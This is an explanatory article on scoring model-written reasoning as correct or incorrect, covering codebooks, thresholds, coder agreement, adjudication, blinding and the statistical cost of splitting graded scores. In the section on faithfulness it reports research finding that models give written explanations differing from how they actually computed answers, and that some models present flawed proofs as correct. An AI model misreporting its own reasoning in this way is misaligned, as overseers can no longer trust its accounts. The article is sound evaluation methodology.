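# Scoring Model-Generated Reasoning as Correct or Incorrect: Binary Coding and Agreement Between Coders

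## What is scored and what two coders do

Language models generate text, and much of it is reasoning, such as explanations, stated rules, proofs, or step-by-step working (called a chain of thought). To measure how good the reasoning is, researchers often have readers label each text correct (1) or incorrect (0). This is called binary coding, the readers are called coders, and the share of texts labeled 1 is the model's accuracy. The practice is older than language models. Social scientists have long used written rules to sort newspaper articles and speeches into categories, a method called content analysis, and psychologists score test answers that people write or speak in their own words.

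In an invented example, a model receives a short story in which Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, and Ben then moves them to a shelf. The question is where Anna will look for the keys first, and why. The model's output is: "In the drawer. She left the keys there, and Ben always puts things back where he found them."

One coder labels this answer correct because the drawer is right, the reason (Anna left the keys there) is the one most people would give, and the remark about Ben is unnecessary. A second coder labels it incorrect because nothing in the story supports the claim about Ben's habits, and the answer leaves out the fact that the question depends on, which is that Anna did not see him move the keys. Both coders have read the answer carefully, but they disagree about how much one bad sentence should count against it and how much of a reason can be left unstated. They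 need a rule to settle this, because rereading the answer won't.

### Why a computer cannot simply match the text

A computer could score the first three words of that answer. Exact matching compares an output with a stored key, and it suits a multiple-choice letter or a single number because so few strings count as right. Even then, it can reject a right answer written in another form. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of automatic checkers, give the example of "1/2" and "0.5", which are equal but which a string comparison may treat as different. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers of mathematical answers. Answers that passed were right over 99% of the time, but the checkers rejected 14% of right answers on average, and more than 40% on general science questions. A rule that does not cover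 units will reject "180 minutes" when the key holds "3 hours".

Some benchmark builders respond by limiting the questions they include. FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, takes only problems whose answers are numbers or objects that an algebra program can compare. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) considers this restriction a drawback because it reduces the range of problems one can test.

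Explanations have no answer key, since two people can explain Anna's choice in almost entirely different words and both be right. A stated rule for an abstract puzzle is even harder to score, because "move the red square one cell right" and "move the red square until it touches the wall" can give the same picture in every example shown and different pictures in the next. Two valid proofs of a theorem may have no lines in common, and a textbook proof with one case missing fails to prove the theorem even though it matches the original almost everywhere. Software can check a proof in a formal language such as Lean, but Gupta and Joshi point out that the check covers only the formal statement, not whether that statement captures the intended problem. A proof in ordinary prose needs a reader, so *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of model-written proofs, relies on human verdicts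 of correct or incorrect.

### The answer, the text and the process behind it

Binary coding of reasoning text is meant to determine whether the text is correct. This is easy to confuse with whether the final answer is correct, or whether the text reflects how the model actually reached that answer, which researchers call faithfulness. These three questions often have different answers for the same response.

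*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern in which a model's answer is right but its written reasoning contains an error. A model calculating the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5 and 12 cm wrongly gives the third side as 16. A few lines later, it adds "the hypotenuse length of 13", which is right, and gets a total of 30 cm without noting any correction. Someone scoring the answer would give it a 1, but someone scoring the text should hesitate, because a reader following the written steps would get 33. The text is also unfaithful, because it omits whatever computation produced the 13.

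Their example of 36 + 59 shows how a model's text can differ from its process. Researchers who traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table ("add something near 36 to something near 60"). When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying. That is a correct way to add 36 and 59, but it isn't what the model did. A model may also reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately, and Barez and colleagues accept that such a text could be faithful.

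| Response | Final answer | Reasoning text | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle: 16 in one step, 13 in the next | Right | Wrong | No |
| 36 + 59, explained by carrying | Right | Right, as arithmetic | No |
| A model misapplies a rule and reports exactly that | Usually wrong | Wrong | Yes |
| Anna's keys | Right | Depends on the rule | Unknown |

Coders cannot fill in the last column by reading. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, since an explanation can be fluent and persuasive without reflecting the computations that shaped the output. Researchers therefore test faithfulness in other ways, such as planting an answer in the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it. In one such experiment that Barez and colleagues review, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the planted answer about 25%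 of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. A high score from binary coding is evidence about the quality of the texts, but it gives very little information about how the model reached its answers.

Coders also confuse whether the answer is right with whether the reasoning is valid. Gupta and Joshi note that if the aim is to reward valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive, meaning an incorrect response that was scored as correct. The same response is fine if the aim is to reward right answers, so a study has to choose its aim before labelling starts. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of flawed reasoning with expert annotations, illustrates the difficulty. On its set of 648 Python questions, the two initial annotators agreed 96.6% of the time. But on a companion set, built around arguments that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, in most cases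 only one of the two annotators found a flaw.

### From one response to a reported accuracy

The answer about Anna's keys can now go through the whole procedure, in an imaginary study of 200 such answers.

The researchers first write a codebook, which gives the rules and examples coders use to choose a label. Suppose it requires the text to give Anna's own last knowledge of the keys as the reason and not to contradict the story. Two coders then label all 200 answers without seeing each other's labels. They still disagree on this answer. The first reads the sentence about Ben as a guess about his habits, which the story does not strictly rule out, and chooses 1. The second cites the shelf as evidence of a contradiction and chooses 0. A codebook reduces this kind of disagreement but rarely eliminates it.

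Suppose a comparison of the labels shows that both coders marked 118 of the 200 answers correct and 58 incorrect. They disagree on the other 24, with only the first coder marking 17 of them correct and only the second marking the remaining 7 correct. Percent agreement, the share of texts given the same label by both coders, is 176 out of 200, or 88%. The 24 disputed answers then go to adjudication, in which the coders discuss them or another coder decides. If 10 are judged correct and the other 14, including the one about Anna's keys, incorrect, the reported accuracy is 128 out of 200, or 64%.

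The paper reports one number, though the same responses could have produced several. The first coder's scores alone would have given 67.5%, and the second's 62.5%. The researchers could also have skipped the discussion and used a conservative criterion, counting every doubtful case as incorrect, which would have lowered the estimate of ability to 59%. Counting every doubtful case as correct would have given 71%.

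Most studies report Cohen's kappa alongside percent agreement. Kappa is the agreement beyond what the coders' label frequencies would produce by chance, divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It depends heavily on prevalence, the share of texts that are correct, because when nearly every text deserves the same label, two coders will agree most of the time even if they barely read the texts.

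Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, applied this procedure to 1,756 explanations that three AI systems, built on older models, had written for their own fixes to faulty programs. Two annotators with three to five years of relevant experience independently judged each explanation as correct, incorrect or "unsure", and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They had the faulty program, the developer's fix, the system's fix and the bug report to work from. Whenever they disagreed or one was unsure, a third, more experienced annotator joined the discussion until they reached a consensus. Each annotator spent about three minutes per explanation, and the work took 178 hours in total. Kappa was 0.78, and the final count was 539 correct explanations (31%) and 1,217 incorrect.

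In one of their cases, reading a system's explanation exposed a wrong fix that had passed every available test. The explanation blamed behaviour that was in fact correct and overlooked the real fault, a missing check for an empty value.

Many studies start with a graded score, a mark with more than two ordered levels, and then reduce it to correct or incorrect. The lowest score that counts as correct is the threshold. Psychologists use both binary and graded scores, sometimes in one study. In *Promoting Mentalizing in Pupils by Acting on Teachers*, Valle, Massaro and colleagues (2016) gave ten-year-olds 1 or 0 for answers about what a character falsely believes, and 2, 1 or 0 for explaining why a character says something strange. Two raters independently scored a third of the responses, with kappas from 0.89 to 1.

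The threshold for counting an explanation as correct can affect the result more than the choice of reviewer does. Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection*, had two reviewers mark 210 explanations of program code by DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B, a fairly small open model. The reviewers could mark an explanation "partial" if the code supported its main analysis but it contained at least one material inaccuracy or unsupported claim. The answer about Anna's keys would fit this category well. When only fully correct explanations counted, the reviewers' totals were 122 and 138 (58% and 66%). When partial ones also counted, the totals were 166 and 195 (79% and 93%). Together, the choices of threshold and reviewer produced results ranging from 58% to 93%.

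Agreement should be measured before coders discuss their labels, because talking until they reach consensus removes the disagreements. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), in which two coders classified 25 comparisons, reports agreement on the labels they chose before any discussion and states that the final consensus codes do not measure agreement. Trad and colleagues calculated agreement after the reviewers had reconsidered their disagreements using the codebook, so their figure of 83% on correctness (kappa 0.50) is probably higher than the reviewers' first, independent marks would have given.

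### Reliability and validity

Agreement figures measure reliability. Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, defines reliability as the consistency of an instrument and validity as correctness relative to a desired standard. In his example, a mercury thermometer repeats its readings to within 0.1 °C and an infrared one to within 0.4 °C, so the mercury thermometer is more reliable. But if its scale were misprinted, its readings would be consistent and still wrong. For binary coding, reliability means that the coders choose the same labels, and validity means that the labels are true.

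Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a prerequisite for showing validity in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, a survey of agreement measures in computational linguistics. If coders agree consistently, we can infer that they understand the guidelines in a similar way. Without such agreement, there is no single set of labels whose correctness we could discuss.

Reliability depends on what coders are asked to judge, so it is not a fixed trait of the coders. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), the same two annotators labelled the same 240 model-written narratives about bushfires on several points. They agreed every time on whether a narrative explicitly asserted an arrest for arson, but they agreed on whether it was responsive to the request in only 126 of the 240 cases (kappa 0.12). The paper reports no result that depends on the responsiveness label. In *Better Understanding, Better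 Fixes* (2026), two annotators looked for invented content in AI-written program repairs and reached a kappa of 0.82 on the repairs themselves, but only 0.49 on the understanding behind them. The annotators agreed less when the judgment was vaguer, and "is this reasoning correct?" is vague until a codebook makes it specific.

High agreement between coders does not show that the labels measure the quality of the reasoning. If a codebook counted every explanation with a right final answer as correct, two coders would agree almost perfectly, but their labels would only show whether the final answers were right. Two coders can also agree on a wrong label, for example when both skim the same step of a proof and miss the same gap. Adjudication would not catch this error because it covers only the texts on which the coders differed. In the imaginary study of 200 answers, the coders agreed on 176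 labels, which went into the reported accuracy without anyone looking at them again.

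## Writing the coding rules and applying them with two coders

The codebook in the imaginary study of Anna's keys had only two requirements, and its coders still interpreted one sentence differently. Real reasoning text requires more decisions. Before labeling begins, researchers must decide what piece of text gets a label, how coders should use a reference solution, how heavily to count a slip, and how to handle answers that are self-contradictory or missing. Published studies have made nearly opposite choices on several of these points, so "accuracy" doesn't mean quite the same thing from one study to another.

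### A whole text or a single step

Coders can give one label to a whole text or a separate label to each step. This choice changes the reported accuracy even when the judgments of individual steps stay the same. Suppose a model writes chains of 20 steps, and each step is right with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The probability that all 20 are right is 0.98^20, or about 0.67, so accuracy would be 98% when coders label steps and 67% when they label whole chains. Whole-chain accuracy would be 90% with 5 steps and 36% with 50, so whole-text coding also gives lower scores to models that write longer chains with the same step accuracy.

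A wrong step often causes errors in the steps after it, so errors within a chain are often not independent. Suppose 100 chains of 20 steps contain 40 wrong steps, which is again 98% accuracy by step. If each wrong step is in a different chain, 60 chains are fully correct, but if the wrong steps come four to a chain, 90 are. You therefore can't convert between step accuracy and chain accuracy without knowing how the errors cluster.

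In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) coded each reasoning step separately. The model reasons about documents it receives with the question, and a step is faithful if each of its claims comes from those documents or follows from them. (This differs from the use of "faithful" that concerns a model's internal process.) Four annotators, working in two pairs, labelled 2,044 steps in 437 responses. For each unfaithful step, they also chose an error type and wrote an explanation. Kappa on the two-way label was 0.82, which is good given that the researchers had picked responses on which three model judges disagreed. Of the responses with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer.

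One of their cases shows why a coder who gives the whole text a single label needs a rule on whether a withdrawn error still counts. An exam question states that anyone who sells an item they know to be defective, while telling the buyer it is sound, commits fraud. Wilton sells Harris a bicycle, knowing very little about its condition, and says it works well. The brakes turn out to be defective. The first step of Qwen3-8B's answer treats this as fraud under the principle. The second step corrects the error, since knowing little about a bicycle is not the same as knowing it to be defective, and the model goes on to choose the right option. Step coding records both the mistake and the correction, because the first step keeps its "unfaithful" label and the second counts as faithful. The triangle solution that gave a side as 16 and later used 13 is a worse case, because the model never withdrew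 the 16. It would be reasonable to code the fraud answer as correct and the triangle solution as incorrect, provided the codebook includes that distinction before coding starts.

Step coding also needs a rule about where to stop. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts read 888 model-written proofs in university mathematics to the end, because the first error in a proof is often not the one that invalidates it. They separated fatal errors, which break the whole argument, from recoverable ones, which a small correction would fix. One proof was meant to show that the circle has the smallest perimeter of all curves enclosing a given area. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions, which is recoverable. Step 9 takes the only candidate curve to be the minimum without proving that a minimum exists, which is fatal. A coder who stopped at the first error would have recorded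 only the recoverable one.

When Kong and colleagues reduce these annotations to two labels, however, they use a conservative criterion and count a proof as correct only if it has neither kind of error. They would have labeled this proof incorrect for the mixed-up signs alone.

### How much can be wrong with a correct proof

*The Open Proof Corpus* contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen judges labelled the proofs, and all of them had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of their country's selection for it. They were instructed to count a proof as correct if it would earn at least 5 of 7 points in full competition marking, and were given examples of proofs that met this threshold and proofs that did not.

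| Costs about one point, so the proof can still be correct | Makes the proof incorrect |
|---|---|
| A small computational mistake that is easy to fix | Calling a step trivial when it is not immediately obvious |
| A missed edge case that is easy to settle | Leaving out heavy algebra, even after outlining the method |
| A skipped step that takes little reasoning or manual work | Generalising from a pattern without describing it rigorously or proving what it requires |
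| | Citing a theorem or source that does not exist or that an online search does not quickly find |

Under a literal reading of the rules, a proof with two small slips keeps 5 points and counts as correct, but a third slip lowers the score to 4 and makes the proof incorrect. The researchers spelled out these allowances to prevent overly strict grading.

The codebook is lenient except for its rule about trivial steps. If a model calls a step trivial and the step is not obvious, judges assume that the model cannot derive it. This rule matches the prompt, which told the models not to skip computations and warned them that judges would treat an unexplained step as one the model could not explain. The rule may still look harsh, since mathematicians often write "clearly" about things they could prove on request.

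The rule about skipped steps is still hard to apply. A proof loses one point if it skips a step that needs little reasoning, but fails entirely if it wrongly calls a step trivial. The boundary depends on what the judge, a former olympiad contestant, finds obvious that day. The rule about theorems is easier to apply because a theorem is acceptable if it has a Wikipedia article, and two judges who look it up will get the same result. Replacing judgment with a lookup should reduce disagreement, but it is somewhat unfair because a model that correctly uses an obscure theorem fails.

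Judges also saw the official solution where one existed. A reference solution speeds up the reading and helps coders notice a missing case, but coders can end up treating it as a template. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) gave their experts a marking scheme for each problem and told them to use it as a guide to the expected route, not as a rigid checklist, so that a valid proof by another route would get its points. A language model had written the schemes, and the experts considered only about 85% of them reasonable and of high quality, which was another reason for caution. *QEDBench* (2026) has the same rule for proofs that depart from the reference.

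A threshold also means little by itself. For one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, the marking scheme that Ma and colleagues print gives 2 of the 7 points for proving a key lemma and caps the score at 5 if the lemma's proof is flawed. Under the corpus's threshold of 5, a coder using this scheme could label a solution correct even if its proof of the key lemma was flawed. The corpus's judges chose the label directly, without such a scheme, and used the 5 points as a guide to how lenient to be. A judge who saw a flaw in the lemma's proof could presumably still reject the solution.

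### Refusals, extra claims and answers outside the scheme

For short factual answers, the reference usually decides the label. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) studied how the mistakes of automated judges distort tests of models' confidence, using human labels for comparison. Their guidelines are short. A correct response contains at least one of the listed reference answers. Refusals, statements that the model does not know, and nonsense such as endless repetition are incorrect. Annotators need not check other claims in a response that contains the right answer, unless those claims are so irrational that they spoil the whole response.

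Under these rules, the answer about Anna's keys is correct because it contains "in the drawer". Coders don't have to check the extra claim about Ben's habits. The rules suit a study of whether a model supplies the right fact, but they would work poorly for a study of explanations, where researchers also want to measure the extra claims.

Two of the paper's authors labelled one model's responses to two sets of questions. Their kappa was 0.88 on ordinary trivia questions and 0.75 on ambiguous ones. The coders, rules and model were the same for both sets, so agreement was probably lower on the ambiguous questions because questions with several defensible readings leave more room to differ about whether an answer matches the references. However, each set had only about 100 responses, so chance could account for part of the gap. Two outsiders who had to learn the coding from the written rules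 might well have agreed less on both sets.

Marking refusals as incorrect is one option. Leaving them out is another, and Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, chose it. They prompted GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both long since superseded, to play children aged one to six. One task repeats the story of Anna's keys with Maxi's chocolate, which his mother moves from a cupboard to a drawer while he is out, and the simulated child has to say where he will look. Coders sorted the first reply into four categories:

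- the cupboard, which is correct
- the drawer, which is incorrect
- nothing, as in "I don't know!"
- something else, as in "in the kitchen".

The accuracy figure included only the first two kinds of reply. The researchers reasoned that a child who says "in the kitchen" has probably lost track of the conversation, which is a different failure from misjudging what Maxi believes. This distinction makes sense in a study of how well models imitate children, some of whom do lose track. Leaving out the irrelevant replies also changes the denominator. If 100 replies included 60 that said "cupboard", 20 that said "drawer" and 20 that were irrelevant, accuracy would be 75% with the irrelevant replies left out and 60% with them counted as incorrect. GPT-3.5-turbo produced more irrelevant replies than GPT-4, so leaving them out made it look closer to GPT-4 than counting them as incorrect would have.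 Readers can check this because Milička and colleagues report the share of irrelevant replies separately.

Coding only the first reply also meant that faulty reasoning could go unscored. One simulated two-year-old answered "Cupboard!", which is correct by the coding table. According to a note the model added in brackets, a child this young may not understand that other people have different knowledge, and would therefore pick the cupboard. But a child with that limitation would pick the drawer. A study of reasoning text would have had to score the note, and would have scored it 0.

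*The Open Proof Corpus* gives the same label to a solution that admits the model could not solve the problem and one that presents a flawed proof as correct. Of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions that the researchers analysed, only 114 openly admitted failure, and all but five of those came from OpenAI's o3. The prompt had told models that admitting uncertainty was much better than making false claims, but the binary label doesn't record this difference. The label is a fair measure of the ability to prove things, but researchers who also care about honesty need to score it separately. Judges could also report malformed problems or solutions, which the researchers then filtered out of the data.

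### From the pilot to the review of disagreements

Grading the corpus took four weeks and began with a pilot in which four experienced judges graded about 300 proofs. Around 35% of these received a second grade, a much higher share than later in the project. Second grades help a pilot find where the rules fail, because they show where two people apply the same rule to the same text and get different results. The researchers monitored the judges closely and encouraged them to ask about even small ambiguities. They then revised the grading interface and instructions to cover the edge cases that came up. Ma and colleagues put their experts through a similar calibration phase before the main grading.

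In the main phase, judges labelled proofs individually and wrote a short justification for each label. They could also comment on particular sentences. Undergraduate problems went only to judges qualified to grade them. All the judges shared a channel for discussing ambiguities. This is a good way to settle what a rule means, but if two judges had used it to discuss a proof they were both grading, it would have undermined the second grade.

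A judge who lacked the expertise for a proof, or found it too convoluted, could abstain. A judge who could decide but was not confident could give a label and mark it "uncertain", which was most useful for nearly correct proofs with a subtle error. Fewer than 3% of the proofs carry this mark. Both options keep forced guesses out of the data. Abstentions need monitoring, however, because they are unlikely to be random. If coders mostly abstain from convoluted proofs and the researchers then drop those proofs, the remaining proofs will be easier to judge than the full set the models wrote.

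About 10% of the project's proofs, or roughly 500, were graded twice, and the judges agreed on 90.4% of them. If that total includes the pilot, about a fifth of the double grading took place before the instructions were final. A coordinator, who was an experienced judge and a core author, reviewed the disagreements as they came in. Each could come from a judge's misunderstanding, an ambiguous instruction, or an error in the proof that one judge had overlooked. The team improved the instructions where that could help, and the coordinator talked to any judge with an unusual number of disagreements.

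Most of the disagreements came from overlooked errors, which clearer instructions could not have prevented. *The Open Proof Corpus* prints a faulty proof by DeepSeek's R1 as an example of a common mistake. The goal is to show that a certain sum is at least 2. R1 correctly derives that the sum is at least 3 − S/3, where S is another expression, and that S is at least 3. But a larger S makes 3 − S/3 smaller, so 3 − S/3 is at most 2, and the two results do not prove that the sum is at least 2. R1 instead writes that 3 − S/3 is at least 2. The wrong inequality sign is easy to miss because both earlier results are correct and the reader expects the conclusion. Any judge who noticed the error would reject the step, but no codebook entry would make it easier to notice.

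The small number of "uncertain" marks fits this account, because a judge who misses an error can't be uncertain about it. Fewer than 3% of proofs seemed borderline to a judge, but judges disagreed on almost 10% of the proofs they both graded, so many of the disputed proofs probably seemed clear to both judges.

A second round of rule-writing helps settle disputes about rules, but catching overlooked errors takes more reading or a form that makes skimming harder. The form in *GRACE* requires a label on every step, so a coder has to stop at each one at least briefly. Coders for the corpus gave only one label per proof, and roughly 4,500 of the proofs had a single reader. If that reader missed the errors in a proof, it is still labeled correct in the data, with no second coder's label to reveal the mistake.

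### How much the second coder reads

Two coders can divide the work in several ways, but they find fewer mistakes with the methods that take less time. The table assumes 1,000 texts and two coders who would disagree on 10% of them if they worked independently.

| Design | Readings before adjudication | Disputes found |
|---|---|---|
| Second coder on 10% of texts | 1,100 | About 10 |
| Second coder on 30% of texts | 1,300 | About 30 |
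| Both coders on all texts | 2,000 | About 100 |
| Second coder reviews the first coder's labels | 2,000 | Probably well under 100 |

Milička and colleagues used the second design. One experienced coder labelled the replies from all 1,296 trials, and another independently labelled 30% of them, or about 390. The two agreed on 95% of the shared replies (kappa 0.88). This is higher than the agreement on proofs in the corpus, as one would expect, because the coders mostly had to check whether the simulated child named the cupboard or the drawer in Maxi's story, and candy or pencils in a second task about a candy box that turns out to hold pencils. A partial second coding like this one estimates how reliable the labels are but does little to correct them, because about 900 replies had only one reader. The estimate also applies to those replies only if the shared ones are a random sample. If researchers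 send the second coder the hard cases, agreement will be lower than it would be for the whole set, and if they send the first few hundred, it may reflect coders who were still learning the rules.

When two coders label every text, the researchers also need a way to settle disagreements. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two experts independently graded all 48 solutions, then reviewed their disagreements together and agreed on one grade for each. Ma and colleagues gave 41% of their 435 proofs to more than one expert and also settled disagreements by discussion. In *GRACE*, a fifth annotator with research experience reviewed each pair's conflicting labels and decided after talking to both annotators. In *QEDBench*, a third expert decides when the first two disagree.

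Whether discussion or a third opinion works better probably depends on where the disputes come from. If one coder has overlooked a reversed inequality, the other can point to it and they can settle the dispute in a minute. If the coders differ about whether a step is obvious, discussion may favour the more stubborn of the two, so a third opinion is worth getting. This second kind of dispute also exposes a gap in the codebook. After adding a rule to fill the gap, the coders should recheck the texts they have already labelled, including those on which they agreed, because the new rule may change some of those labels too.

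In the last design in the table, the second coder is not independent, because they check the first coder's labels. This seems like less work than coding from scratch, but it can inflate agreement. Suppose that in the imaginary study of 200 answers, where two independent coders disagreed on 24, the second coder had instead reviewed the first coder's labels. Doubtful cases can go either way, so the reviewer might let most of them stand and overturn only 8. The paper could then report 96% agreement instead of 88%, although the answers, coders and rules were the same. The 96% would measure how often the second coder accepted a label. A review is a decent way to catch blatant mistakes, and for a fixed budget it may be better than no second reading. But it can't supply an agreement figure, and it is weakest at catching errors the first coder overlooked, since a reader who has just seen the word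 "correct" has less reason to look for a wrong sign.

### What coders should not see

The same reasoning applies to other information that could bias a label. Judges in *The Open Proof Corpus* saw each proof without the name of the model that wrote it. Otherwise, a judge who expected one model to be better might have accepted its borderline steps more readily, and the accuracy figures would have partly reflected the models' reputations.

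Judges can sometimes recognise a model from its writing even when its name is hidden. Gemini-2.5-Pro cited the same geometry problem from the 2004 olympiad shortlist in more than 15 solutions, often for problems that had nothing to do with geometry. No other model did this, so a judge who had noticed the pattern could have identified the model at once. A solution that frankly admitted failure was almost certainly written by o3. Researchers could remove such clues, but they would then be editing the text they want to score, so it is usually better to leave them in and accept imperfect blinding.

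Adjudicators can also be blind. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a rule that combined several model judges disagreed with the human grader on 121 of 1,000 proofs. The researchers gave 40 of these to a stronger model, GPT-5.5, which graded them without seeing the human's grade or the judges' scores. It agreed with the human on 22 and with the judges on 18. If it had known which grade came from the human, a bias toward either side could have skewed the split regardless of the proofs' quality. The near-even split suggests that many of these disagreements were not obvious errors by the judges, though a second model's grades don't prove that the human labels were doubtful.

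A harder decision is whether to give coders help from a machine. After several hundred proofs, the corpus's researchers began giving judges a short summary of each proof and a list of up to four possible issues, both written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which they instructed not to give a verdict. Judges reported that the summaries made them noticeably faster and better at finding errors. They needed that help because most disagreements came from errors someone had missed.

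The list could bias the judges' labels. The prompt told o4-mini to flag anything doubtful and, if it found nothing, to assume that it had not looked closely enough. A judge could therefore see a list of suspected problems next to a sound proof. To check for bias, the researchers compared how often human judges agreed with o4-mini's verdicts before and after the summaries were added. They found no significant difference and concluded that the summaries had introduced no bias.

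That is reassuring, but it isn't a strong test. The researchers were adjusting the mix of problems, adding harder international ones when models did too well, and R1 replaced another model partway through, so the proofs before and after the change differed in kind. Showing the summaries for a random half of the proofs would have separated the effect of the summaries from the effect of the changing mix. The comparison also cannot rule out shared errors. If two judges read the same list and both check a step less carefully because o4-mini failed to flag it, they may agree on a wrong label, and their agreement could be mistaken for evidence of careful grading. This is especially worrying for o4-mini's own proofs, which outnumber those of any other model in the corpus, because o4-mini judged its own proofs less accurately than other models' proofs. The researchers did leave the summaries out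 of experiments in which o4-mini had selected the proofs to be graded.

Discussion between the coders is the last influence to control, and the simplest way is to save each coder's first labels before they talk. The grading tool in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* stored each score with its written justification, and the researchers computed agreement from these records.

Comparing each coder with the final labels, rather than with the other coder, overstates agreement. In the imaginary study, the coders agreed on 176 of 200 answers and disagreed on 24. Because there are only two labels, the final label for each disputed answer matches exactly one coder, so the disputes add an average of 12 matches per coder. If adjudication leaves the agreed labels unchanged, the average coder matches the final labels on 176 + 12 = 188 answers, or 94%, whatever the adjudicator decides. In general,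 coders who agree on a share p of the texts will match the final labels on an average share of (1 + p)/2, so even two coders who disagreed on every text would average 50%.

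## What is lost and gained when graded scores become two labels

In some studies, such as *The Open Proof Corpus*, coders choose a label directly. In others they give graded scores, and the researchers make the cut afterwards. If s is a text's graded score and t is the threshold, the label is

L(s) = 1 if s ≥ t, and 0 if s < t.

Accuracy at threshold t is the share of texts with a score of at least t. Marks from 0 to 7 allow seven thresholds, since t = 0 would pass every text.

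At a threshold of t = 6, a proof marked 5 gets the same label as a blank page. Discarding that difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A's ten proofs get five 7s and five 0s, and model B's get ten 4s. Model B has the higher mean score, 4 against 3.5, but model A has five proofs labeled correct and model B has none.

| | Mean mark | Accuracy at t = 4 | Accuracy at t = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
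| Model A | 3.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 4.0 | 100% | 0% |

With the same marks from the coders, B has the higher mean and leads by a wide margin at t = 4, but A leads by an equally wide margin at t = 6.

The mean mark equals the sum of the accuracies at all seven thresholds, because each proof passes at as many thresholds as its mark. A proof marked 4, for example, passes at thresholds 1 to 4 and fails at the other three. For A the sum is 7 × 0.5 = 3.5, and for B it is 4 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 4. If one model is at least as accurate as another at every threshold, no choice of t can reverse their order. If one model has the higher mean but the other is more accurate at some threshold, the first must be more accurate at a different threshold.

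The mean gives every step on the scale the same weight, so it doesn't settle which model is better. Raising ten proofs from 3 to 4 counts as much as raising ten from 6 to 7, although only the second change produces finished proofs. Model A is the better choice for someone who needs theorems proved, but a mathematician who wants a promising start on every problem might prefer B.

### The statistical cost of the cut

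Researchers often test whether reasoning quality is related to other factors, such as the length of the text or the size of the model. Reducing graded scores to two labels weakens any such measured relationship.

Jacob Cohen, the psychologist after whom kappa is named, worked out by how much. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, assumes that two variables follow a bivariate normal distribution, in which each is normal and any relationship between them is a straight line. Their correlation is r. If a researcher replaces one variable with two labels, the correlation becomes

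r × h / √(p(1 − p)),

where p is the share of cases above the cut and h is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut. For a cut at the mean, which is also the median of a normal distribution, p is 0.5 and h is 0.399, so the correlation shrinks to 0.798 of its former size. The share of variance explained, which is the square of the correlation, shrinks to 0.637 of its former size.

The power of a study, meaning its chance of detecting a real correlation, depends roughly on the sample size times r², so keeping 64% of r² has about the same effect as discarding 36% of the sample. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002), in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, give an example with 50 cases and a true correlation of 0.40. Power is 0.84 with the original scores and 0.63 after a median split, the same as 32 cases would give with their original scores. In Cohen's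 own examples the loss is about 38% of the sample, with 80 cases after the split giving the same power as 50 with their original scores.

Splitting scores away from the middle loses more information. At one standard deviation from the mean, Cohen's multiplier falls to 0.66, equivalent to losing about 55% of the cases. Studies of proofs often split scores this way. Ma and colleagues report a mean of 2.38 and a median of 1 for the expert marks in ProofBench, their set of 435 model-written proofs. A median split would only separate worthless proofs from nearly worthless ones, so a useful threshold has to be much higher.

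Those marks are also not normal, so the 36% doesn't apply to them directly. Cohen argued that departures from normality matter little unless they are extreme, and that in real data the multiplier might be 1% to 15% higher. For proof marks, the departure can be extreme. If the other variable has a straight-line relationship with the marks, the multiplier is the correlation between the marks and their own labels. It is 0.80 for normal scores split at the mean and 0.87 for marks spread evenly from 0 to 7 and cut at 4. For model A, whose marks are all 0 or 7, it is exactly 1, so the cut doesn't weaken the correlation. Researchers can calculate the multiplier from their own marks before deciding whether to cut them.

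If the relationship between two variables isn't a straight line, the labels can hide it completely. For example, if proofs improve with length up to two pages and then get worse, a comparison of long and short proofs might find no difference in quality.

Comparing long with short proofs also means cutting proof length into two categories. Cohen assumed that this second cut would apply the multiplier again, but MacCallum and colleagues point out that the correct result for two cuts at the mean is 2 arcsin(r)/π. The correction is small for weak correlations (0.26 instead of 0.25 when r is 0.40) and large for strong ones (0.71 instead of 0.57 when r is 0.90). With both variables cut, power drops to 0.45 in their example with 50 cases.

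All of these losses concern relationships between variables, so a study that only estimates the share of proofs that deserve at least 6 points loses nothing by cutting at 6.

### Gradual improvement that looks like a jump

Suppose model B improves steadily, from ten 4s to ten 5s and then ten 6s. Its mean rises by one point each time, but its accuracy at t = 6 stays at 0% and then jumps to 100%. Real marks vary more, so real jumps are less abrupt.

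Labelling whole chains of steps has a similar effect, shown here again for 20 steps with independent errors.

| Steps that are right | Chains that are fully right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 85% | 4% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

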